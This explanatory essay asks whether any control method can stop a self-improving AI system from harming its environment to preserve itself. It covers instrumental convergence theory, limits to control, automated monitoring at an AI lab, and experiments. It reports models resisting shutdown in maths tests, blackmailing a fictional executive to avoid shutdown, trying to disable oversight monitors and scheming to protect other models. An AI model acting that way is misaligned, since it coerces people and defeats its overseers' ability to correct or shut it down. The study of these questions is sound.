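# Can any control method stop a self-improving AI system from harming its environment to preserve itself?

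## What exactly is being asked?

Self-improving AI systems become more capable by changing their own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tools or hardware, or by building their own replacements. AI safety researchers want to know whether any method could stop such a system from changing its surroundings in ways that keep its machinery running and harm people. Some treat this as a hard engineering task, while others think that no method can succeed over the long run, however good the engineering.

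In the extreme case, an AI system would run its own mines, silicon refineries, chip plants, power stations and data centres without any people. The refineries would melt silicon at about 1,400 °C, the chip plants would etch wafers with toxic chemicals, and everything would give off waste heat. Hardware survives a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so air or water that would kill people might not harm the system. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) that most of the Earth's surface is now far from ideal for such machinery, and that the system would remake it in large steps over time.

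### Two kinds of system, two routes to harm

That picture combines two properties, but a system can have one without the other. A *self-improving system* changes itself, or builds successors, to become more capable. (A *successor* is the system that results when an AI system modifies itself or builds another.) A *self-sufficient system* can maintain and replace all its own parts, including hardware, without people. A language model that rewrote its own training code in a rented data centre would be self-improving, but it would shut down within days if people stopped running the power grid. A fleet of robots and factories that rebuilt itself to the same plan for centuries would be self-sufficient, but it would not become more capable.

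Ellen calls the self-sufficient kind "fully autonomous AI" and includes learning in the definition, because he thinks a system with fixed code could not keep itself going in a changing world. His definition therefore excludes the unchanging fleet. Keeping the two ideas apart is still useful, because the two main arguments for expecting harm apply to different kinds of system. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. It requires a capable system with a goal, but that system could depend on people for every chip. *Substrate-needs convergence* is the thesis that selection among the parts of a self-sufficient system drives its effects towards what its hardware needs, whatever goals its makers gave it.

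The harm could look the same on either route. For example, a system with a goal might plan to release scalding water into the river that cools its data centre, to keep the servers running. An inspector who could read the plan would see that it involved the river, and giving the system a different goal might remove its reason for the discharge.

Now suppose the system runs a thousand plants whose cooling settings differ slightly, some by accident and some by trial. Plants that release more heat break down less often. The system copies the settings of whichever plants have run longest without a fault, and after many rounds nearly all the plants release more heat, though none of the system's plans involve the river. Each altered setting is a *variant*, meaning any changed piece of code, weights or hardware configuration that can persist or be copied. *Selection* is the process by which variants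 that cause their own persistence or copying become more common. Giving the system a new goal could leave the copied settings unchanged. Both processes could also run at once in the same system, as Ellen expects.

We must also choose how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. Ellen poses the control problem in terms of human extinction. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an older description of the same line of research, Ellen calls an AI system safe if conditions on Earth stay within the range that humans need to survive. A system that ruined every fishery but left people alive would meet that definition, though most people would say it had harmed its environment. If no method can prevent extinction, then no method can prevent harm. The reverse does not follow, because a method that keeps humanity alive might still permit enormous damage.

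### What a control method has to do

A *control method* is any means, built in or external, of keeping a system's effects within chosen limits. The term covers training a system to hold acceptable goals, correcting errors as they arise, adding *impact measures* (penalties in the system's objective for how much it changes its surroundings), and installing off-switches. Off-switches work only on a *shutdownable* system, one that neither resists nor seeks shutdown when its operators can order it.

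Ellen holds that all such methods must repeat five steps: detect what is happening, model the environment, simulate how effects will spread through it, compare those effects with reference values, and correct them. A household thermostat is a simple example. It detects the air temperature at one spot on a wall. Its model is the assumption that this spot represents the whole room. It simulates almost nothing, since the designer worked out beforehand that running the boiler raises the reading. It compares the reading with the number on the dial and corrects the temperature by switching the boiler on or off.

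The thermostat succeeds because its job is small. Only one quantity matters, somebody has chosen the right value for it, the boiler can produce heat faster than the house loses it, and the room does not alter the thermostat. Even so, a faulty boiler can fill the house with carbon monoxide while the thermostat holds it at 20 degrees, because nothing in the loop detects the gas. A controller for the system with the mines and chip plants would have to detect effects at all those sites and everywhere downstream of them, and simulate the behaviour of parts that the system has not yet built. It would also need reference values for whatever people need to live, and it would have to work even though the system changed between one reading and the next.

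Ellen argues that the losses at each step compound. For example, if each of the five steps handled 95% of the dangerous effects that reached it, together they would handle about 77%. But a control loop runs repeatedly, so a thermostat that misses a draught at noon can respond to it five minutes later. Whether the losses accumulate therefore depends on whether a missed effect can still be corrected on the next pass, or has already done its damage or altered the controller.

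Ellen's claim that control always takes the form of a feedback loop also looks a little too strong, since a fence limits where cattle go without sensing anything. He could fairly answer that fences rot and somebody has to inspect them, which brings the loop back on a longer timescale. His framing of the issue survives these quibbles. No control is complete, so what matters is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, though he doesn't quantify either.

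### Three meanings of "stop"

Much of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a method to stop the harm. The strictest standard is a permanent guarantee. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* comes close to it, defining "long term" as perpetuity in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. In his 2025 essay, Ellen calls certainty too stringent a test and would accept a sound guarantee that the chance of extinction stays below an acceptably low limit over perhaps 500 years. The weakest standard is prevention in the cases tested, which is all that any experiment can show directly.

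A control method cannot guarantee safety forever if its failure rate settles at a fixed level above zero, however small. Suppose each self-modification breaks a safety property with probability *p*, independently of the others. The *cumulative failure probability*, which is the chance that at least one of *n* modifications breaks the property, is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, this probability is about 0.1% after a thousand modifications and 63% after a million, and it approaches certainty as the modifications continue. For a permanent guarantee, the failure rate would have to keep falling fast enough for the sum of all future rates to stay small.

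The bounded standard is demanding, but it allows some risk. A ceiling of 1% over 500 years works out to a risk of about one in 50,000 per year, or about one failure in 18 million modifications for a system that modifies itself once a day.

Tests alone cannot come close to establishing such numbers. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, another thousand modifications would have about a 95% chance of breaking the property. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which real ones would not be, since successors might inherit a fault or a later modification might repair it. A proof or a good understanding of the mechanism could also justify more confidence than counting trials does.

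So the same method can pass by one standard and fail by another, and people can appear to disagree about AI when they disagree about timescale. One commenter on Ellen's essay pointed out that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, so it would be remiss to leave out the timescale. The commenter granted that a very large system, given a very long time, would end up with AIs optimised solely for their own propagation, but expected the effect to be too weak to measure before the sun dies. Ellen answered that extinction would take at most hundreds of years, but admitted that he could not calculate the actual rate. The two hardly differ on whether a method could be guaranteed to work for ever, but they give opposite answers for a period of 500 years, and neither offers a calculation.

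### Where the question came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, set out what an impossibility proof would have to show in a 2006 passage that Ellen quotes. One option was to prove that an AI system cannot move to new hardware, or modify itself on the hardware it has, while its way of making decisions stays knowably stable. The other was to prove that nobody can bind those decisions to the consequences the programmers intended, given that the system's picture of the world keeps changing. Both options included the qualification "bounded low cumulative failure probability", so Yudkowsky was already asking for bounded risk rather than certainty. He did not claim that anyone had met this burden of proof.

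In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers worked to prevent this. His argument shifted attention from whether a system's goals would stay stable to how it would behave under almost any goal.

Forrest Landry and Ellen, whom Landry mentored, developed a different argument in the early 2020s. They doubt that goals are the right focus, because selection among a system's parts could shift its effects away from any goal. Ellen presented the argument on the forum LessWrong in June 2023, in the essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* The literature is still small. *Limits to Control*, the forum's index page for this work, lists ten posts up to August 2025, seven of them by Ellen or Will Petillo.

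A three-day workshop at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, in June 2025 was meant to present the argument to a wider group. The programme that the organisers, Horizon Omega, published in *Limits to Control Workshop* included a talk by the futurist Anders Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Ellen said a month later that Sandberg and Landry had planned to work through some of Landry's reasoning at the workshop but got distracted by other discussions. The organisers had said they might write a summary report with agreements and open questions, but their page still has none. So there is still no estimate of how fast selection would act, which is the estimate that would matter most to the 500-year version of the question.

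### How far self-improvement has gone

Ellen does not expect self-sufficient AI within the next few years. Self-improvement has come much further, at least in a partial form where people and AI systems build the next model together. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where Claude does large chunks under close direction. Claude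 did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

The same release describes a working control loop in which software already does most of the detecting and comparing. About 30,000 AI agents were active at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. It also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human.

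Estimates of how much all this speeds up progress have changed within months. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of pace, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in August 2026 the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes the central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the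 threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The filing names no models and gives no date or size for the expected acceleration. A day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

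The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but only tentatively, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence; METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid handing competitors a roadmap, and said that it was hard to state exactly how much AI is speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

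People still direct that research, and most of the speed-up comes from how they use Claude as an assistant. However, METR reported some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

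## Why would a self-improving system preserve itself at the expense of its surroundings?

Instrumental convergence depends only on a system working out what would help it reach its goal, not on malice or a survival instinct. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

### Omohundro's argument

A chess-playing robot can't win any more games once someone unplugs it. If it ranks possible futures by how many games it wins in them, it will rank those in which it loses power early near the bottom and choose actions that avoid them, even if no programmer gave it a goal of preserving itself.

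The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. If an engineer changed the goal from chess to draughts, the robot would keep running but win no more chess games. By its present ranking, that is about as bad as losing power, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change, even if the new goal would suit it well afterwards.

Resources such as space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. More processors would let the robot search more moves, and more electricity would run more processors. If its goal covers only chess, the robot would give no weight to whoever was using the electricity before. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get others' resources. It also predicts some harmless behaviour, such as finding better ways to use solar energy.

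Finally, the robot has a reason to improve itself. Adopting a faster search algorithm takes effort once but helps for the rest of the robot's working life, so the robot gains most by making the change early. But a mistaken edit that changed its goal would also last, so Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before they change anything. He doubts that barriers to self-modification would stop them, because a system that could not edit its own code might build a second system to do the forbidden computation.

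In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls these tendencies "drives". He allows that designers could counteract them, so his argument does not rule out control methods.

Omohundro's argument assumes that a capable system will have consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find and remove such inconsistencies, until it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that an agent who never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of removing them.

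### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom gave the argument its present name and stated it more carefully. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to seek self-preservation, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these would raise their chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He pairs this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, a very capable system may not have kind goals, and even one with a harmless-sounding goal may cause harm.

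Bostrom thinks an agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its presence there would help achieve that goal. Because software can copy itself, he thinks keeping its goal intact is more important than preserving any particular machine. A chess program with a thousand copies could lose one data centre without much loss to its goal, though it would still need working hardware somewhere.

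An agent sometimes has reason to change even its final goals. It might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, for instance, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might also delete a part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. Omohundro allows for similar exceptions but regards most of them as unusual.

An agent with a limited goal may still have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be sure, then build a better instrument to check the measurements. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has a reason to continue if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing to get more resources. But Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources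 or have equally powerful competitors.

### From survival to environmental damage

A system could preserve itself without harming anyone, for example by keeping a backup, so self-preservation alone doesn't explain why it would damage its environment. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to provide the missing step.

They divide the universe into regions. Each region has a state, which changes according to what the agent does there. The agent also holds a pool of resources, which it can allocate among the regions and which determines the actions open to it. Its utility is the sum of a separate score for each region:

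U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible strategy that leads to the final state with the highest total score. If a region's score stays the same whatever happens there, the agent is *indifferent* to that region, even if people live there.

In the model, an agent that is indifferent to the people's region can still have reason to take resources from it, because it can use them in other regions. Suppose a series of actions in the people's region yields new resources and uses up none of the agent's existing ones. Solar panels come close to this, since they take energy to build but later produce at least that much. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal strategy extracts something from the people's region. This also holds when the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere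 is larger than the most it could lose there.

Their toy example, the Bit Universe, makes this easy to calculate. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. Take two regions of four bits each and an agent that starts with no energy. The people's region reads 1010, a pattern that its inhabitants happen to need. The other reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. The best strategy depends on how much the agent values a 1 in the people's region:

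| Value of a 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four bits burned | four 1s |
| 0.25 | all four bits burned | four 1s |
| 2 | 1111 | one 1, three bits burned |

If the agent left the people's region alone, it could only burn half the other region to improve the rest, and would finish with two 1s there. Burning the people's region doubles that score. The last row is also bad for the inhabitants, because although the agent now values their region highly, it values 1s there and they needed 1010. To protect them, its utility function would have to include what they need or stop it from optimising so thoroughly.

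Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several reassuring arguments. One is that a powerful system would ignore the Earth because space contains so many resources. But abundance elsewhere does not make nearby resources worthless. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. To show that the system would leave this energy alone, someone would have to argue that it would use more resources collecting the energy than it gained. Another argument is that trade and cooperation also help with almost any goal. In the model, the agent does trade, but only while it gains more by trading than by taking resources. They think trade could remain the better option while a system is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

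The model has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The agent effectively knows everything about its universe and always finds the best plan. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for example with a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if some region enters a certain state. Human resistance appears only as one more thing that reduces the agent's net gain from taking resources. The theorems therefore describe what a sufficiently capable system would do if it could find a way, but not how capable a real system would have to be.

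### Why three outcomes beat one

The Bit Universe fixes the agent's goal in advance. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli studied many possible goals. They represented each goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state of an environment, and studied *optimal policies*, the rules of behaviour that collect the most reward. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

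Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown therefore leads to the best outcome with probability 1/4, and staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

Shuffling a fixed set of rewards gives the same number. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining eighteen. "Most reward functions" means roughly that, for any goal that favours shutdown, more of its rearranged versions favour staying on than favour shutdown.

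But the figure depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose the three outcomes of staying on are painting a wall red, blue or green. If we care only whether the wall gets painted, these count as one outcome, and the probability drops to 1/2. It also drops to 1/2 if we keep the colours separate but split shutdown into three outcomes, according to whether the staff store, sell or scrap the hardware. With *m* shutdown outcomes and *n* others, the probability of staying on is *n*/(*n* + *m*), but we can't tell from the mathematics alone which *m* and *n* describe a real data centre.

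Some ways of counting are easier to defend than others, because a running system can usually bring about more varied futures than one in storage, and sorting hardware into finer categories does not change that. However, the calculation requires the rewards to be independent. If the same feature of a goal determines the value of all three paint colours, they count as closer to one option. The 3/4 is best read as an illustration of how options add up, not as an estimate of how likely any AI system is to resist shutdown.

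### Gallow's even odds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis and reaches a much weaker conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Every possible world has the same expected value for her, values above and below that expectation are equally likely, and learning how much she values one world reveals nothing about how much she values the others. Gallow then asks which choices these desires would make rational.

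In a one-off decision between any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one keeps her alive and the other ends her existence. Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to her promoting her own survival, and he says the same of acquiring resources and improving her own reasoning.

Gallow also points out that something can be useful for an agent to have but irrational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build better technology only delays the milk.

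The calculations that give even odds and 3/4 are both correct, but they differ in who or what settles the outcome after Sia stays on. If chance picks among the three outcomes, Sia compares shutdown with their average, and by symmetry she prefers staying on half the time. If Sia can choose, she compares shutdown with the best of the three and prefers staying on with probability 3/4. In a version of this second case in Gallow's paper, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. With four prizes in total, and no other differences between them, she waits with probability 3/4.

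Gallow finds that Sia, a randomly motivated agent, is biased towards choices that leave more choices for later. He insists that this differs from a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If the game has at most two rounds, she has three plans, and two of them begin with pulling the trigger. In a longer game, she becomes much more likely to play because a larger share of her plans begin that way.

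He finds a modest bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping one's desires. The second is closer to what Bostrom expected. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires in a way that guarantees she picks *a*. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever of *a* and *b* she now prefers, and if she changes them, she will get *a* with altered desires. When we draw the values of these three outcomes independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

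None of this shows that Sia would be safe. Gallow argues that the biases alone do not make catastrophe likely, and that each one's effect on humanity depends on the situation. Eliminating people might remove a threat to Sia's goals, but it might also leave her with fewer choices to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

### Are goals drawn at random?

Gallow's method sets how much Sia values each complete history of the world independently of the others, even when two histories differ only in whether she stopped calculating pi for a while to dismantle a city. Resources then lose most of their general usefulness, because she is as likely to dislike the act of gathering them as to like it.

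Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume almost the opposite. Their agent scores a few features of the world and is indifferent, or nearly so, to everything else. Extra energy has no drawback for such an agent unless getting it changes something the agent scores. Much of the disagreement depends on this assumption. An engineer who specifies an objective usually names a small number of quantities, which is closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But a system that learns from huge amounts of human text might learn preferences about many things, including whether cities are dismantled, and we can't predict from either model what those preferences would be.

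Gallow assumes random sampling for the sake of argument but doubts that it is realistic, since a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. The same doubt applies to the power-seeking theorems. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, stresses that they describe tendencies across a range of goals and establish nothing definite about any particular agent. A developer who rewards a system for accepting shutdown is choosing from the quarter of cases in which the system prefers shutdown.

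In a 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli addressed a different weakness. Real systems do not follow optimal policies, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. They extended the result to a broad class of *retargetable* decision-makers, whose behaviour can shift towards different outcomes when someone changes their objective. In the example with four outcomes, an agent that picks at random between the two highest rewards still chooses shutdown only a quarter of the time, averaged over all 24 arrangements. Even an agent that always picked the *lowest* reward would stay on in eighteen of them. The tendency arises because the agent stays on in more of the possible outcomes, so imperfect reasoning does not remove it.

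This answers the complaint about optimality well, but not the complaint about how goals arise. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made some progress on the second complaint in 2023. They considered the set of goals compatible with a system's training and argued formally that an agent with a goal from that set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training might determine what the system does in familiar situations but leave its preferences in a new one open. They still assume that training produces some goal and that the agent reasons from it.

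Clark tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. If an agent must operate for a certain period to achieve its goal, shutting down earlier makes success less likely, provided the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. This holds whether such goals are common or rare. Clark acknowledges that Gallow's analysis does not support a general bias towards survival, and that one cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. For example, a delivery robot might lose something by switching off before it arrives, but lose more by taking the time to disable its switch.

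The theory therefore gives a reason to expect pressure towards self-preservation in systems that pursue long-term goals and control what happens next, but it does not predict how strong that pressure is in a trained system. Researchers can test for it directly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which some models resisted shutdown in scenarios that researchers had designed to provoke resistance.

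### Features to manage, or faults to remove?

If instrumental goals follow from having an end and a way of pursuing it, it may be a mistake to treat them as bugs. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) develops this view from Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which is what must be true for an end to come about. For example, someone who wants a house needs certain materials in a certain arrangement, even though nothing in the nature of bricks and beams makes them form a house.

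On Fourie's account, designers give an AI system an end through training and deployment. Given that end, enough time to pursue it, and a particular environment, some means become necessary whether or not anyone asked for them. For example, a system rewarded for long-term planning may need to acquire more computing power if it runs where computing power is scarce. Fourie calls this the ordinary working of the system, not a malfunction. He adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training data, user requests and infrastructure interact in unforeseen ways. He concludes that people should keep instrumental goals within acceptable bounds, since they cannot eliminate them all.

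The advice seems sensible, but instrumental goals vary a lot in how necessary they are. A system that sorts one morning's post, for example, has little use for a second data centre. Fourie draws on this variation when he suggests limiting the actions open to a system and shortening its effective planning horizon, the period over which it weighs the results of its actions. A system that plans only an hour ahead has less need to secure next year's electricity. If changing the end, the horizon or the environment can make an instrumental goal unnecessary, designers can sometimes remove it as well as manage it. However, a self-improving system might rewrite its horizon and its list of permitted actions.

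### What self-improvement adds

Omohundro (2007) claims in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement pushes systems towards a common architecture, where they allocate resources like the rational agents of economic theory. That claim depends on the disputed step about removing inconsistencies. A weaker argument holds without that step, because greater capability changes the quantities used in the other arguments.

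Self-improvement most directly increases the number of options a system has. A system that can only write text gains little control over the world by staying on. If it learns to run laboratories, hire contractors and design chips, it can reach many more outcomes. In the simple model, going from three outcomes to 99 raises the probability that staying on is optimal from 75% to 99%. The true increase could be much smaller because real outcomes are not independent lottery draws, but a greater ability to steer events should still make staying on more likely to be optimal. That ability also makes resources easier to take, which weakens the condition that kept trade attractive in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

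How far ahead the system plans also matters. Suppose an upgrade stops all other work for ten days and then makes the system 10% faster. The system makes up the lost work only after 110 days, counting from the start of the upgrade, so it benefits only if it plans at least that far ahead. A system that plans one month ahead would skip the upgrade, while one that plans over decades would give up much more at the start, for example to build power stations. Better forecasting can lengthen useful plans even if nobody changes the goal, because distant effects become predictable enough to influence decisions.

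An agent may also have reasons to limit its self-improvement. Bostrom notes that better reasoning has drawbacks, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for becoming more intelligent itself. Gallow adds that Sia cannot easily foresee what she will choose after an upgrade. Her desires slightly favour options that leave less to chance, so there is some reason to think she would be less likely to improve herself.

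Self-modification also makes it more urgent for a system to protect its goal. Besides guarding the goal against outsiders, a self-improving system has to avoid damaging it by mistake, because every successor would then work towards the wrong end. This gives it a reason to check each change carefully, and perhaps to refuse any upgrade it cannot check. Researchers have formally studied whether a system could prove that its successors will keep its goals.

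This caution could slow self-improvement, which might give people more time to notice problems. But the system would have the same reason to resist its developers when they try to correct a goal they got wrong. If it gets better at preserving its goals before they find the error, each round of improvement makes the correction harder.

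## What have experiments with current AI systems shown?

To find out how strongly trained models resist shutdown, researchers have given language models a task, threatened to shut them down before they finished, and recorded what they did. Others have let agents modify themselves and checked whether their safety training survives. (An *agent* here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending email.)

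### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave language models a series of maths problems. The model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

Chin reports that in early trials OpenAI's o3 model prevented shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Palisade later tested thirteen models, and Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to comply. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when also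 told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team think these results have a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran several versions of it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, 1,000 times each:

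| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The team defined compliance more strictly than Palisade did. Gemini had to request the next problem immediately, so a run counted as a failure if Gemini first looked around or tried to save its answers. Gemini complied in 7% of runs by this definition, but it did not necessarily sabotage its shutdown in the other 93%.

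When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The user had asked for two incompatible things without making clear which took priority, and the resistance disappeared once the instructions made this clear. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Gemini's reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle, in 33% of the failures without an advance warning and 89% of the smaller number of failures with one.

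One reader objected that the team had dismissed the interesting part of the result. The reader suggested that the model may recognise that staying on would help it, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, developers could suppress each bad behaviour they thought of, but not the reasoning that produces new ones. A member of the team answered that "I can't finish this task if I'm off" is a narrow inference from the facts of one situation, and differs from a general tendency to stay on that a model might acquire in training. The reader rejected this distinction, arguing that a system that thinks harder will draw the same inference in more situations.

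In the last row of the table, Gemini complied every time once its task was over. This is evidence against a standing preference for survival, but instrumental convergence also predicts it for a system whose goal ends with the task. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has no use for electricity after its last game. A system with an open-ended goal would never finish its task.

Thorstad also cautions that the test involves a single task and that shutting the model down protected nobody from harm, so we can't infer that models would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, and thinks most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems generous, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten unless told not to.

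The effect of an instruction also depends on details that a developer might overlook. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own. Palisade had varied both the wording of its instructions and their position, placing them either in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This may be why Chin gives a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under the strengthened instructions, while Thorstad gives 2% for the strongest wording.

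### Blackmail in a company inbox

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, also from 2025, gave models a more harmful way to avoid shutdown. According to Chin's review, the researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated firm, each with an ordinary business task and access to fictional emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

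The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they stressed that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Instructing the model not to blackmail anyone or leak information made the behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it. Because this was a direct prohibition, ambiguity about which instruction took priority is a less convincing explanation here than in the maths test.

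Models seem much more likely to resist control when the prompt strongly emphasises their goal. In December 2024 Apollo Research, another testing group, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. The model tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and in less than 1% without the strong wording. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a similar finding from Google DeepMind in March 2026. Scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the goal's importance, and the prompts that businesses use almost never do.

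If stronger goals produce more resistance, that fits Omohundro's reasoning well. It also means nobody can estimate the rate of blackmail in ordinary offices from the rate in a scenario built to provoke it.

Experiments may also make models that recognise a test look safer than they are. Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it identified the scenario as a test. However, the runs that seemed real to Claude may have differed from the others in other ways.

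Anthropic has since reduced the behaviour through training. Chin reports that in its May 2026 study, *Teaching Claude Why*, training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic also found four other kinds of misconduct in high-stakes tests, including covert tampering with code and help with fraud. Chin infers that the same underlying motive will lead to other misconduct. The findings support a weaker conclusion, that training away one bad behaviour can leave unrelated ones in place, because helping a user commit fraud has no obvious benefit for a model's survival.

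### Hunger and poison on a grid

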